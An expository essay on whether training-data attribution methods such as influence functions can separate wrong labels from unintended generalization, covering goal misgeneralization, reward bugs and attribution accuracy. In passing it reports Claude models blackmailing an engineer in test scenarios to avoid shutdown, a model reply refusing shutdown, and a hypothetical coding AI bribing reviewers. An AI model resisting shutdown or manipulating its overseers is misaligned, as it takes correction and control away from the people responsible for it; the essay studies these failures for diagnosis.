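# Can data attribution tell wrong labels from unintended generalization of correct data?

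## Two explanations of a model's failure: wrong labels or unintended generalization

In the simplest kind of machine learning, each training example pairs an input with a label, the output the model should give, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. If the model then fails in use, there are two broad explanations. Some of the labels may have been wrong, and the model learned those errors. Or the labels may have been right, but the model generalized from them to new inputs in a way nobody intended. Data attribution methods, which trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples, are one possible way to tell these explanations apart.

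The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. Developers can correct wrong labels or fix the process that produced them. If the labels were right, developers have to add kinds of input that the training data lacked, or change the model and the way it learns.

Anthropic faced this choice with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) lists three hypotheses about the reason. The training meant to make Claude well behaved might have accidentally rewarded such conduct. The model might have generalized badly from some other part of its training. Or the safety training might have had gaps, in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text.

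The developers now think gaps in the safety data were largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of that data was ordinary chat, while the blackmail scenarios had the model acting on its own with software tools. Further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made the models better behaved, which counts against the other two hypotheses. Adding more varied instructions and tool definitions that the task did not need substantially reduced the misbehaviour. If the developers had blamed accidental rewards, they would have looked for bad rewards and left the gaps unfilled.

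### Wrong labels

A label can be a category name, a sample answer for the model to imitate, or a person's choice between two summaries. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries out actions and training makes the well-scored ones more likely, the score, or reward, serves as the label. The intended label for an input is the one the designers would give it on reflection, and a label error is any recorded label, preference or reward that differs from it. Because the standard is the designers' intention, a labeler can follow every instruction and still produce label errors.

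That happened at OpenAI in 2019, when the company gathered about 60,000 human labels to train its language model GPT-2 to summarize texts. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the labelers preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original. OpenAI did not share that preference, but it had only asked them to ensure accuracy, and the models learned to copy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the research paper on the same work, describes the general method, in which people answer questions, a reward model learns from their answers, and the language model then trains against that reward. The labelers' preference for copying could therefore pass through the reward model to the language model. The models generalized as expected, doing on new articles what the recorded preferences favoured, and the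 natural repair would be to give the labelers better instructions.

A reward can also be wrong without any labeler making a mistake. In one run during the same project, a code change flipped the sign of every reward, so training favoured the opposite of what people had asked for. The bug also flipped the penalty for straying from the original model's way of writing, and the resulting model still wrote natural language but was optimized for negative sentiment.

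### Right labels, unintended generalization

Correct labels do not fully determine how a model behaves on new inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this. Training searches a family of functions f_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, for one that earns a high score s(f_θ, D_train) on the training data. Suppose that two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on D_train but behave differently on new data, D_test. Because the labels fit both, the learner determines which one training produces. The learner is everything that turns data into a model: the architecture, the starting weights, the training objective, the optimizer and the random seed. Its inductive bias is its tendency to produce some of the functions that fit the training data rather than others. Unintended generalization is behaviour on new inputs that fits the correct training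 data but not the designers' intention.

The running example is an agent, a program that acts in a simulated world, whose task was to visit coloured spheres in an order drawn at random at the start of each episode. It earned a reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a penalty for reaching a wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order sometimes accompanied it and left at unpredictable moments. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route for later. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and did far worse than a policy that acts at random. The agent also received its past rewards as an input, so in principle it could have detected that the route was wrong.

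Every reward in training was correct, and none was given for following the expert. But whenever the expert was present, following it took the same moves as visiting the spheres in the right order. The learner may have leaned towards following because its training objective also included predicting the partner's position, though Shah and colleagues do not test whether that mattered. The suggested remedy, training with a wider range of partners, broadens the data's coverage without correcting any of the existing data.

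This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. The term applies only when the model stays competent and still appears to be pursuing some goal. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That is also a failure to generalize as intended, but a less worrying one, because an agent that stands still earns roughly zero reward, while one that competently follows the wrong partner is penalized repeatedly.

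Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, where it earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin could be anywhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. The reward rule stayed the same throughout, so fixing a failure by adding data does not show that the old data contained errors.

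One of their maze experiments comes close to isolating the inductive bias. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line was tested in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. The training rewards were consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. Excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way, the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines or yellow things, and the training data would be identical in both cases.

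Langosco and colleagues expect learners to pick up proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring reward more often. This can happen even when the training data is not strictly ambiguous. In a game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by collecting apples and could pick up shields for protection from monsters that chased it. Agents trained on short episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, went on gathering shields at the expense of apples in episodes of 200 steps, long after the monsters were mostly gone. Shields had never earned reward directly, but gathering them had worked well enough in training. It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory, since many of the published examples were constructed deliberately, though the sphere-visiting agent was not.

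### Where to draw the line

AI alignment research has older names for roughly these two causes. Outer misalignment is a fault in the training signal, which fails to capture what the designers want. Inner misalignment is a fault in the trained model, which fails to pursue what the signal rewards. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo (2022) argues that when a model misbehaves in a setting it wasn't trained in, its behavior can depend only on the rewards it received earlier and how it generalizes from them. He therefore redefines the distinction by cause, separating failures that stem mainly from incorrect training rewards from those that stem mainly from inductive biases. He expects more of the second kind the further the new setting is from the training environment.

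The word "primarily" matters in that definition because both factors contribute to everything a model does. To make the division more precise, Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few easily fixed examples would have had a big effect, the failure was mainly due to the rewards. It was mainly due to the learner if strong biases would have made the misbehaviour hard to prevent by any change of rewards. These are the two ends of a scale, and they do not cover every case. With OpenAI's flipped sign, correcting a few rewards would presumably have changed very little, yet nobody would blame the learner.

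There are two alternatives to Ngo's division by root cause, one of which compares objectives. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the ideal objective, which describes the behaviour the designers have in mind; the design objective, which the designers train on; and the revealed objective, which best describes what the model does. A failure is outer if the ideal and design objectives differ, and inner if the design and revealed objectives differ.

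This works well for CoinRun, where a few lines of code define the reward. It works much less well for a hypothetical case that Shah and colleagues describe, in which an AI system writes changes to software, people merge the good ones, and their verdicts supply its reward. Suppose that people judge every change correctly during training, but after release the system starts bribing them to merge worthless ones. The failure is inner if the design objective was a change that works, as judged by a programmer, because the system no longer pursues that objective. It is outer if the objective was a click on the merge button, because the system still pursues those clicks. The training record fits both descriptions. To choose between them, one must decide what reward people would have given in situations that never came up in training, and those rewards cannot have shaped the model because nobody gave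 them.

The other alternative, classification by generalization, avoids this problem by considering only the data the model trained on. A failure is outer (label error) if the feedback on that data was bad, and inner (unintended generalization) if the feedback was good but the model still behaved badly on new inputs. This classification is the most useful of the three for developers deciding what to fix, because bad feedback calls for a better feedback process, while bad generalization calls for more varied data or a different learner. Under the comparison of objectives, a failure can count as outer even when the feedback is wrong only on inputs that training never included, so correcting the feedback would change nothing.

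Telling wrong labels from unintended generalization still requires a definition of good feedback. Suppose the software-writing system was rewarded in training for useful changes that it made only to win people's trust. Those rewards were correct if good feedback means rewarding useful work, but they were all label errors if it means rewarding useful work done for the right reasons.

In a more ordinary example from Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never took the unethical option on offer, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant was also more likely to reason about its values brought the rate down to about 3%. Whether the weaker transcripts were wrongly labelled depends on whether the label covers the assistant's reasoning as well as its actions, because the actions were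 the intended ones but the reasoning perhaps was not. Ngo accepts that the boundary between the two explanations can shift in this way. If developers learn to base rewards on a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, more failures will count as errors in the reward.

The root-cause approach looks better suited to cases in which the labels are slightly wrong and the generalization is also poor. Its weakness is that most failures are mixtures of this sort, and many have no single root cause. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), which credits the point to Rohin Shah, states that classifying particular failures can be "challenging and inconsistent in practice" because one kind of failure can cause the other. A forum post, *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, attributes the CoinRun failure to the reward, the training levels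 and the learning algorithm together. Its argument about the reward is weak, because an agent that ran to the right would have earned the proposed speed bonus just as well while the coin was at the right-hand end. Its argument about the training levels is strong, given how much it helped to place the coin randomly in 2% of them.

Failures of language models can be harder to classify. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its fine-tuning covered mostly innocuous questions, for which an informative answer was always right. If so, the advice was an unintended generalization. But the labelers were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may well have preferred such answers, in which case the failure came from wrong labels. One of InstructGPT's developers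 guessed that the labelers had been divided, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

Finding a faulty reward does not always fully explain a failure either. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. But the habit also spread to conversations in which the Nerdy reward had never applied, and that spread came from how the models generalized. In another case, after incidents in which Claude models gained access to real third-party systems, Anthropic reviewed one model's training in 2026 to find the source of its biased reasoning, but could not identify a single root cause.

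Data attribution seems like the natural tool for such cases because it estimates how much individual training examples contribute to a model's behaviour, and Ngo's test measures how much of a failure comes from a few correctable examples. If a handful of mislabelled examples drove the behaviour, the developers would know what to correct, and if none did, they would have some reason to look at the coverage of the data or at the learner.

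## What an influence score measures and how it is estimated

The most direct way to learn what one training example contributed to a behaviour is to retrain the model without it and see what changes. This requires a full training run per example, which is infeasible for a large dataset. An influence score estimates the result without retraining. It measures how the behaviour responds to a tiny change in the example's weight and extrapolates to removing the example.

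### Deriving the score

The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the score as follows. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ),

where ℓ(zᵢ, θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on example zᵢ. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss of one example, z. The objective becomes J(θ) + εℓ(z, θ), and its minimum, θ*(ε), moves as ε changes. At a minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes) is zero, so

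∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H · dθ*/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0, and hence dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The vector −∇ℓ(z, θ*) is the direction in which training on the example moves the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens this vector in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and shortens it in directions where the loss rises steeply.

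To get from parameters to behaviour, choose a number B(θ) that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule, the influence score of z is

I(z) = −∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

In the original average, z has a weight of 1/N, so removing it means setting ε = −1/N. The predicted change in the behaviour is then −I(z)/N.

A positive score means the example promotes the behaviour, and removing it should weaken the behaviour. Researchers often use the model's loss on a test answer as B, and a positive score then means the example makes the answer worse.

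A one-parameter example shows how accurate the extrapolation is. The data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². The average loss has second derivative H = 1 and is lowest at the mean, so θ* = 1. The gradient for the 4 is 1 − 4 = −3. If the behaviour is θ itself, the influence score of the 4 is 3, and the predicted effect of removing it is −¼ × 3 = −0.75. The mean of the remaining numbers is 0, so the true change is −1.

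The formula underestimates the change because it keeps H fixed, whereas removing the 4 also removes its share of the curvature. The exact minimum is θ*(ε) = (1 + 4ε)/(1 + ε), whose slope is 3 at ε = 0 and increases as ε falls to −¼. When one of N numbers is removed, the formula predicts (N − 1)/N of the true change in the mean, so with a thousand numbers the error is only 0.1%. The error is larger when many numbers are removed together. If a fifth of them are removed, the formula predicts only 80% of the change.

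### Turning a behaviour into a number

When the behaviour is a single output, B can be the log-probability of that output. Grosse and colleagues did this for a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential pretraining texts shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with a human crew to stay.

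Flattery or malice can be worded in many ways, so a score computed from one reply may reflect incidental details of that reply. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) examined a fine-tuned model's reply that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

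Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, the paper on an open-source attribution library of that name, describe a way around this problem. The developer samples several responses to a prompt that tends to bring out the behaviour. A second language model acts as judge and gives each response a score rᵢ for how strongly it shows the behaviour. The query then weights each response by how far its score lies from the average r̄ for that prompt:

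B(θ) = Σ (rᵢ − r̄) log p_θ(responseᵢ).

If one response out of four scores 1 and the others 0, the weights are 0.75 for the first and −0.25 for each of the rest. A training example gets a positive influence score if it makes the first response more likely relative to the others. The loss comes from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the influence scores, and the approach can only trace behaviour that appears in the sampled responses.

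Quirke and colleagues cite an earlier project that used such a query to trace emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Removing the data flagged by the query reduced misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more.

### Approximations for large networks

The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training reaches it. Neural networks usually have many equally good settings, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian, H, is also far too big to handle directly, since for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion rows and a billion columns. Existing methods differ in which parts of the calculation they leave out.

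EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the influence formula and simplifies H. It first replaces H with a related matrix that cannot have negative curvature, and adds a small constant, called damping, so that the matrix always has an inverse. It then treats the layers as unrelated, which splits the matrix into one block per layer. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, that block still has about a million rows. EK-FAC approximates the block by combining two matrices of about a thousand rows each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Finally, EK-FAC corrects the size of the curvature along each direction that the two matrices define.

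Grosse and colleagues applied this method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, although they included only some of the layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. According to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the method requires storing about 70 billion estimated values for a model of 7 billion parameters. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. It also uses only the finished model, so it cannot distinguish examples that came early in training from those that came late.

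TracIn follows training instead of using the Hessian. At each of several saved checkpoints, it takes the dot product of the gradients for the training example and the test answer, and multiplies it by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the example also improves the test answer. The sum of these products estimates how much the example helped the test answer over the course of training. The sum doesn't account for the effect of later training, which may have amplified or erased each contribution. Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), therefore say it is unclear how TracIn's scores relate to the effect of removing an example, though they note its good record at finding mislabelled data.

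Unrolling accounts for later training by treating the whole run as one long calculation and working backwards through it. An exact version has to recover the model's state at every step. SOURCE, proposed by Bae, Lin and colleagues, divides the run into a few segments. It assumes that within each segment the average gradient, curvature and learning rate stay constant, and that the variation from one step to the next is independent. Under these assumptions, an early example's effect fades in directions where the loss curves steeply, because later steps overwrite it, and survives where the loss is flat. SOURCE can handle models that stopped training early or trained in several stages. However, it has to repeat the EK-FAC computation for each checkpoint or segment, and it doesn't capture rapid changes within a segment.

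Ranking by activations takes the least compute of these methods. A probe is a direction v in a model's internal activations that represents a behaviour, and the simplest ranking scores each training example by how far its activations lie along v. To show how this differs from an influence score, Kowal and colleagues start with the influence of an example on the probe's activation, replace H with the identity matrix, and drop the terms that describe how learning from one input carries over to another. The result is roughly the difference along v between the activation of the recorded answer and that of the answer the model would have given anyway. The simplest ranking leaves out the model's own answer, so it can flag an example from which the model has nothing left to learn.

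Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simplest ranking and about 1,160 seconds with influence functions, not counting the work of approximating H. But the simplest ranking no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. It worked well when the training data resembled the test. When the training data was faulty solutions to school mathematics problems and the behaviour was malice, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. On a real collection of assistant conversations, it gave the best result of any method tested. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest kept the model's full ability to follow instructions and cut its malice score from about 2.3 to 0.8 on a 100-point scale.

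### How well the estimates match retraining

In the example with four numbers, the estimate was −0.75 and retraining gave −1. Removing the 4 changes the mean by −1 whether the 4 was a typing error for 0 or a genuine measurement. Even a perfect estimate of retraining would therefore share any limits retraining has as a guide to causes. Most research on the accuracy of influence scores concerns only how well they match retraining, not whether retraining answers the developer's question.

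For neural networks, that match was at first very poor. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared predicted and actual changes after removing single examples. The correlation was 0.999 for logistic regression, a simple model that meets the assumptions of the derivation, and 0.03 for a small neural network.

Bae, Ng and colleagues split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained model. Second, damping holds the parameters close to where they are. Third, training normally stops early, so some of the change seen after retraining comes only from training for longer. The last two parts, the straight-line extrapolation and the rough inversion of H, turned out to be small. The influence scores closely matched a different quantity,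 which is how the trained model would change if it adjusted to the removal of one example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions nearly the same (a correlation of 0.97 for the same network). Bae, Ng and colleagues concluded that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores for language models only against this substitute, so their results do not show whether the scores match retraining.

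Later studies mostly use the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers retrain the model many times, each time removing a different random subset of the data, and compare the ranking of the actual results with the ranking that the summed influence scores predict. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) got scores close to 1 with *MAGIC*, which computes the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step. They fixed the random seed and the order of the data so that only removing examples could change the result. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 when they removed 1% of the data, while EK-FAC did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, for the same reason as in the example of the mean.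 Quirke and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2, using 400 retrained models. The scores were 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, which compresses gradients to handle very large datasets.

MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as the training run itself. A judge-weighted query needs only one pass, however many responses it combines. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) introduces two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that estimate all the scores for many separate queries from a limited number of passes.

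One common error is easier to fix. Most methods that follow the training run assume plain gradient descent, but language models are nearly always trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum from earlier ones. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected the formula for AdamW and compared the scores with the results of retraining with the example left out of a single update. The correction raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28, although at a much lower learning rate it rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Large steps and long runs both make the straight-line extrapolation less accurate.

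MAGIC also fails on long runs, at least so far. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed and left 45% of the scores without a finite value. Capping the numbers prevented the overflow, but the resulting scores agreed with retraining hardly better than chance (0.17 and 0.22, each from only 12 retrained models). Over windows of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.99. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, the kind of comparison that TracIn adds up, scored near zero on the same tests. Near-exact attribution is therefore realistic for a short fine-tuning run, but not yet for a behaviour that developed over all of pretraining.

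Even an accurate ranking may hold for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of individual blocks of text was almost uncorrelated with the old one (correlations between −0.01 and 0.09). Such a ranking describes the data together with one particular learner, including its seed, which may be what a developer wants when investigating why a specific model failed. To correct the data and train again, a developer needs an average over several seeds, which Ilyas and Engstrom suggest computing by running MAGIC once for each.

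Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. In every run, worked examples and bare arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their scores averaged out near zero. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. The test used the same format as the worked examples, which probably enlarged the difference. Still, attribution methods generally assume that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the individual effects. That assumption would have been badly wrong here, since adding up the scores would suggest that worked examples hardly mattered.

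### Tests that do without retraining

Retraining a large model hundreds of times is impractical, so many studies use a test that needs less compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) separates tests against retrained models from retrieval tests, which check whether a method ranks known supporting documents first. The choice of method also matters. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found low agreement between full rankings based on gradients, activations and surface similarity.

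*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods at choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at all three. In choosing pretraining data, a simple classifier of educational value did at least as well as gradient similarity with a tenth of the compute. Attribution did better at tracing facts, after the researchers altered names in the documents so that a keyword search could no longer find the answers.

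The toxicity task comes closest to a search for label errors. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well each method could find them. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe replies to toxic prompts, such as refusals. The prompts in these examples resemble those in the unsafe ones, but the labels are what the developers intended. For Llama 3.1-8B, the detection score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.99 to 0.59 for activation similarity and from 0.63 to 0.37 for LESS, a method based on gradient similarity. The score for WildGuard, which classifies the text itself, only fell from 0.83 to 0.82.

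The attribution methods flagged many of the refusals as unsafe. This was a failure of detection, but not necessarily an error in estimating influence, because a refusal can strongly affect how a model answers toxic prompts. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made the retrained models safer, but a developer who looked only at the ranking could easily have deleted correct examples along with the wrong ones.

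## What removing data can and cannot show about causes

Suppose a developer could replace the approximations described above with removal tests, retraining the model without any chosen set of examples, as often as necessary, and measuring exactly how its behaviour changed. A complete set of these tests would show which examples a failure depended on, but not whether their labels were wrong. A label is wrong only relative to what the designers intended, and retraining doesn't use any information about their intentions.

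### The intended label is missing from the calculation

Write D for the recorded training data, L for the learner and B for the number that measures the behaviour. Removing a set of examples, S, changes the behaviour by

Δ(S) = B(L(D without S)) − B(L(D)).

The result of a removal test depends on the recorded data, the learner and the chosen behaviour. Whether an example contains a label error also depends on its intended label, which is not in the formula. Two developers with the same data, learner and test may want different things from the model. Every removal test will give them the same result, even if the dataset is full of label errors for one developer and has none for the other.

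Developers often build an intended label into B, for instance by measuring the probability of the right answer to a test question. But that label is for the test input, and it does not specify what the labels of the training inputs should have been.

### An example with two diagnoses

A model with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Each item has a shape and a colour, both coded as +1 or −1, and the model receives them as the pair (shape, 2 × colour). Shape and colour have the same value in every training item, so the only training inputs are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The recorded label equals the shape value.

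The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), and the sign of the prediction is its answer. Both kinds of training item impose the same condition:

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the shape, and (0, 1/2) use only the colour. This learner picks the solution with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is w = (1/5, 2/5). Because the colour has the larger input value, it contributes 4/5 to the prediction for (1, 2), and the shape contributes 1/5.

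For an item with shape 1 and colour −1, the input is (1, −2) and the model predicts 1/5 − 4/5 = −3/5. The designers wanted +1.

If the designers wanted the model to report the shape, every training label was right, and the model generalized from them in an unintended way. If they wanted the opposite of the colour, every training label was wrong, because an item with colour 1 should have had the label −1 but got +1. Both intentions require +1 for the test item. The data, the model, the failure and the result of every removal test are the same in both cases.

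The removal tests are uninformative here. Removing one item changes nothing, because the others impose the same condition. The influence formula gives every item a score of zero, because the model fits each label exactly and the gradient of the loss is zero. Removing all the items leaves w = (0, 0) and a prediction of 0, so the failure depends entirely on the training data as a whole and not on any single item.

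Other changes are more revealing. The last two columns of the table show how many of the four possible items the model gets right.

| Change | Prediction on the test item | Right out of 4 if shape was intended | Right out of 4 if the opposite of colour was intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one item removed | −3/5 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour scale reduced from 2 to 1/2 | +3/5 | 4 | 2 |
| Intended labels installed | −3/5 (shape) or +3/5 (opposite of colour) | 2 | 4 |
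| Item (1, −2) added with label +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 |

Reducing the colour scale to 1/2 changes the learner's preference without changing any labels. The training condition becomes w₁ + w₂/2 = 1, the smallest solution is (4/5, 2/5), and the prediction for the test item is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5. At a scale of 1, the two features would cancel and the prediction would be 0. The reduced scale corrects the prediction for the test item under both intentions, even though every label is still wrong under one of them. Fixing a failure by changing the learner therefore does not show that the labels were right.

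Replacing the training labels with the intended ones does distinguish the two cases. If the intended label was shape, the labels don't change and the model still fails. If the intended label was the opposite of colour, all the labels flip, the weights become (−1/5, −2/5), and the model gets everything right. However, the developer can run this test only if they already know the intended labels.

The added item is correctly labelled under both intentions, and adding it also corrects the model's output on the test item under both. It adds the condition w₁ − 2w₂ = 1, which leaves (1, 0) as the only solution. A developer who checked only the test item would conclude in both cases that the data had a gap. But if the opposite of colour was intended, the model is still wrong on every item of the most common kind in its training data. The developer would again need to know the intended labels of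 those items to notice this.

Every label in a dataset can be wrong in practice, as when OpenAI's flipped sign reversed every reward in a training run. There is also good evidence that a model can generalize wrongly from correct labels. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 correctly labeled items. One feature always matched the label. Another, ten times larger, matched it only about 90% of the time, and 298 more were random noise. The model fitted all the training items but scored below 40% on test data in which the larger feature usually did not match the label.

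The explanation is similar to the one for shape and colour. Standard training tends towards the smallest weights that classify every item with some margin, and a large feature needs only a small weight. The model classified the remaining 10% of items by memorizing their noise. Changing the loss to favour equal margins reduced this kind of failure on image and text tasks.

Scale is only one reason a model may rely on a feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites an experiment on images containing two objects with opposing labels, in which models tended to classify by the object that covered more pixels. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a theoretical study of linear networks, argues that the bias toward large margins is not the only reason shortcut features dominate.

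### Whether the data can reveal their own errors

Label errors are usually a minority, so we can sometimes recognize them because they disagree with the labels around them, but only if we make assumptions. Suppose a dataset contains two kinds of input, and 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second are labeled "positive". The labels might all be correct, with each kind a mixture of positives and negatives. Or every input of the first kind might really be negative and every input of the second kind positive, and the labelers got a random fifth of the labels wrong. The recorded data would be the same in both cases, and so would the result of every removal test.

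Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, also point out that without further assumptions, different combinations of true classes and error rates can produce exactly the same recorded data. They show that this ambiguity disappears if the chance of an error depends only on an input's true class and the classes differ from one another in a specified mathematical way. Under those conditions, one can estimate both the error rates and the probability of each true label from the noisy data alone.

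More labels for each input can also help. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) finds that the correct labels are not identifiable in general when each example has a single noisy label, and proposes generating additional ones. Additional labels should help most when their errors are independent. They would not have helped with OpenAI's summaries, because the labelers shared a preference for copied sentences.

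None of this resolves the shape-and-colour example, because the errors in it follow a rule. A dataset with all its labels swapped has the same internal structure as a correct one. Researchers who study random label errors usually rule out such a swap at the start. For example, *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) includes a condition that holds as long as errors are not too common. Such a condition is often reasonable, but it relies on what the developer already believes about the labelers.

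### Overdetermination

When removing an item changes nothing because the remaining items are enough to produce the failure, philosophers would call the failure overdetermined. Overdetermination has long been a problem for the view that a cause is, in the philosopher David Lewis's words, "something that makes a difference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have been enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so neither throw made a difference by Lewis's test.

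According to Hitchcock (2007), many philosophers take such cases to show that an effect need not depend on each of its causes. Lewis thought people had no clear intuitions about these cases, which made them a poor test of any theory. Hitchcock's 2001 remedy was to ask whether Suzy's throw would have mattered if Billy had not thrown. It would have, so her throw counts as a cause.

The same remedy works for training data. Once all the other shape-and-colour items are gone, removing the last one changes the prediction from −3/5 to 0, so each item is a cause in Hitchcock's sense. For a real dataset, a developer would have to test the effect of removing each example after removing many different combinations of the others. This would better identify which examples contributed, but it still would not show whether their labels were right.

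The order of training can raise a related problem. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle, although Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, a model can learn a pattern from an early training example, so that later examples of the same pattern add nothing. Removing the early example then has no effect, because the model learns the pattern from a later one instead. A method such as TracIn, which adds up the effects of the training steps that actually happened, could still give the early example credit.

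Real datasets contain a lot of this redundancy. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, removed about 90% of their training images of handwritten digits, and about 40% of their images of everyday objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Examples that are redundant in a large dataset can still be needed in a small one. When the researchers removed nearly all the data, models trained on the examples ranked least important did better than models trained on those ranked most important.

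A failure can also have a cause spread over so many examples that removing any small set changes little. One would expect scores near zero if thousands of labels shared the same mistake, but also if thousands of correct labels failed to rule out the same unintended generalization. A developer who finds no influential examples should therefore not conclude that the labels are correct.

### Group effects that do not add up

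Removing one example at a time can miss a cause, so the next step is to remove groups. Testing every possible group is infeasible. Checking every set of 10 examples out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, according to *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026). The usual shortcut is to add up the individual scores, but the total can misstate the group's effect even when each score is exact.

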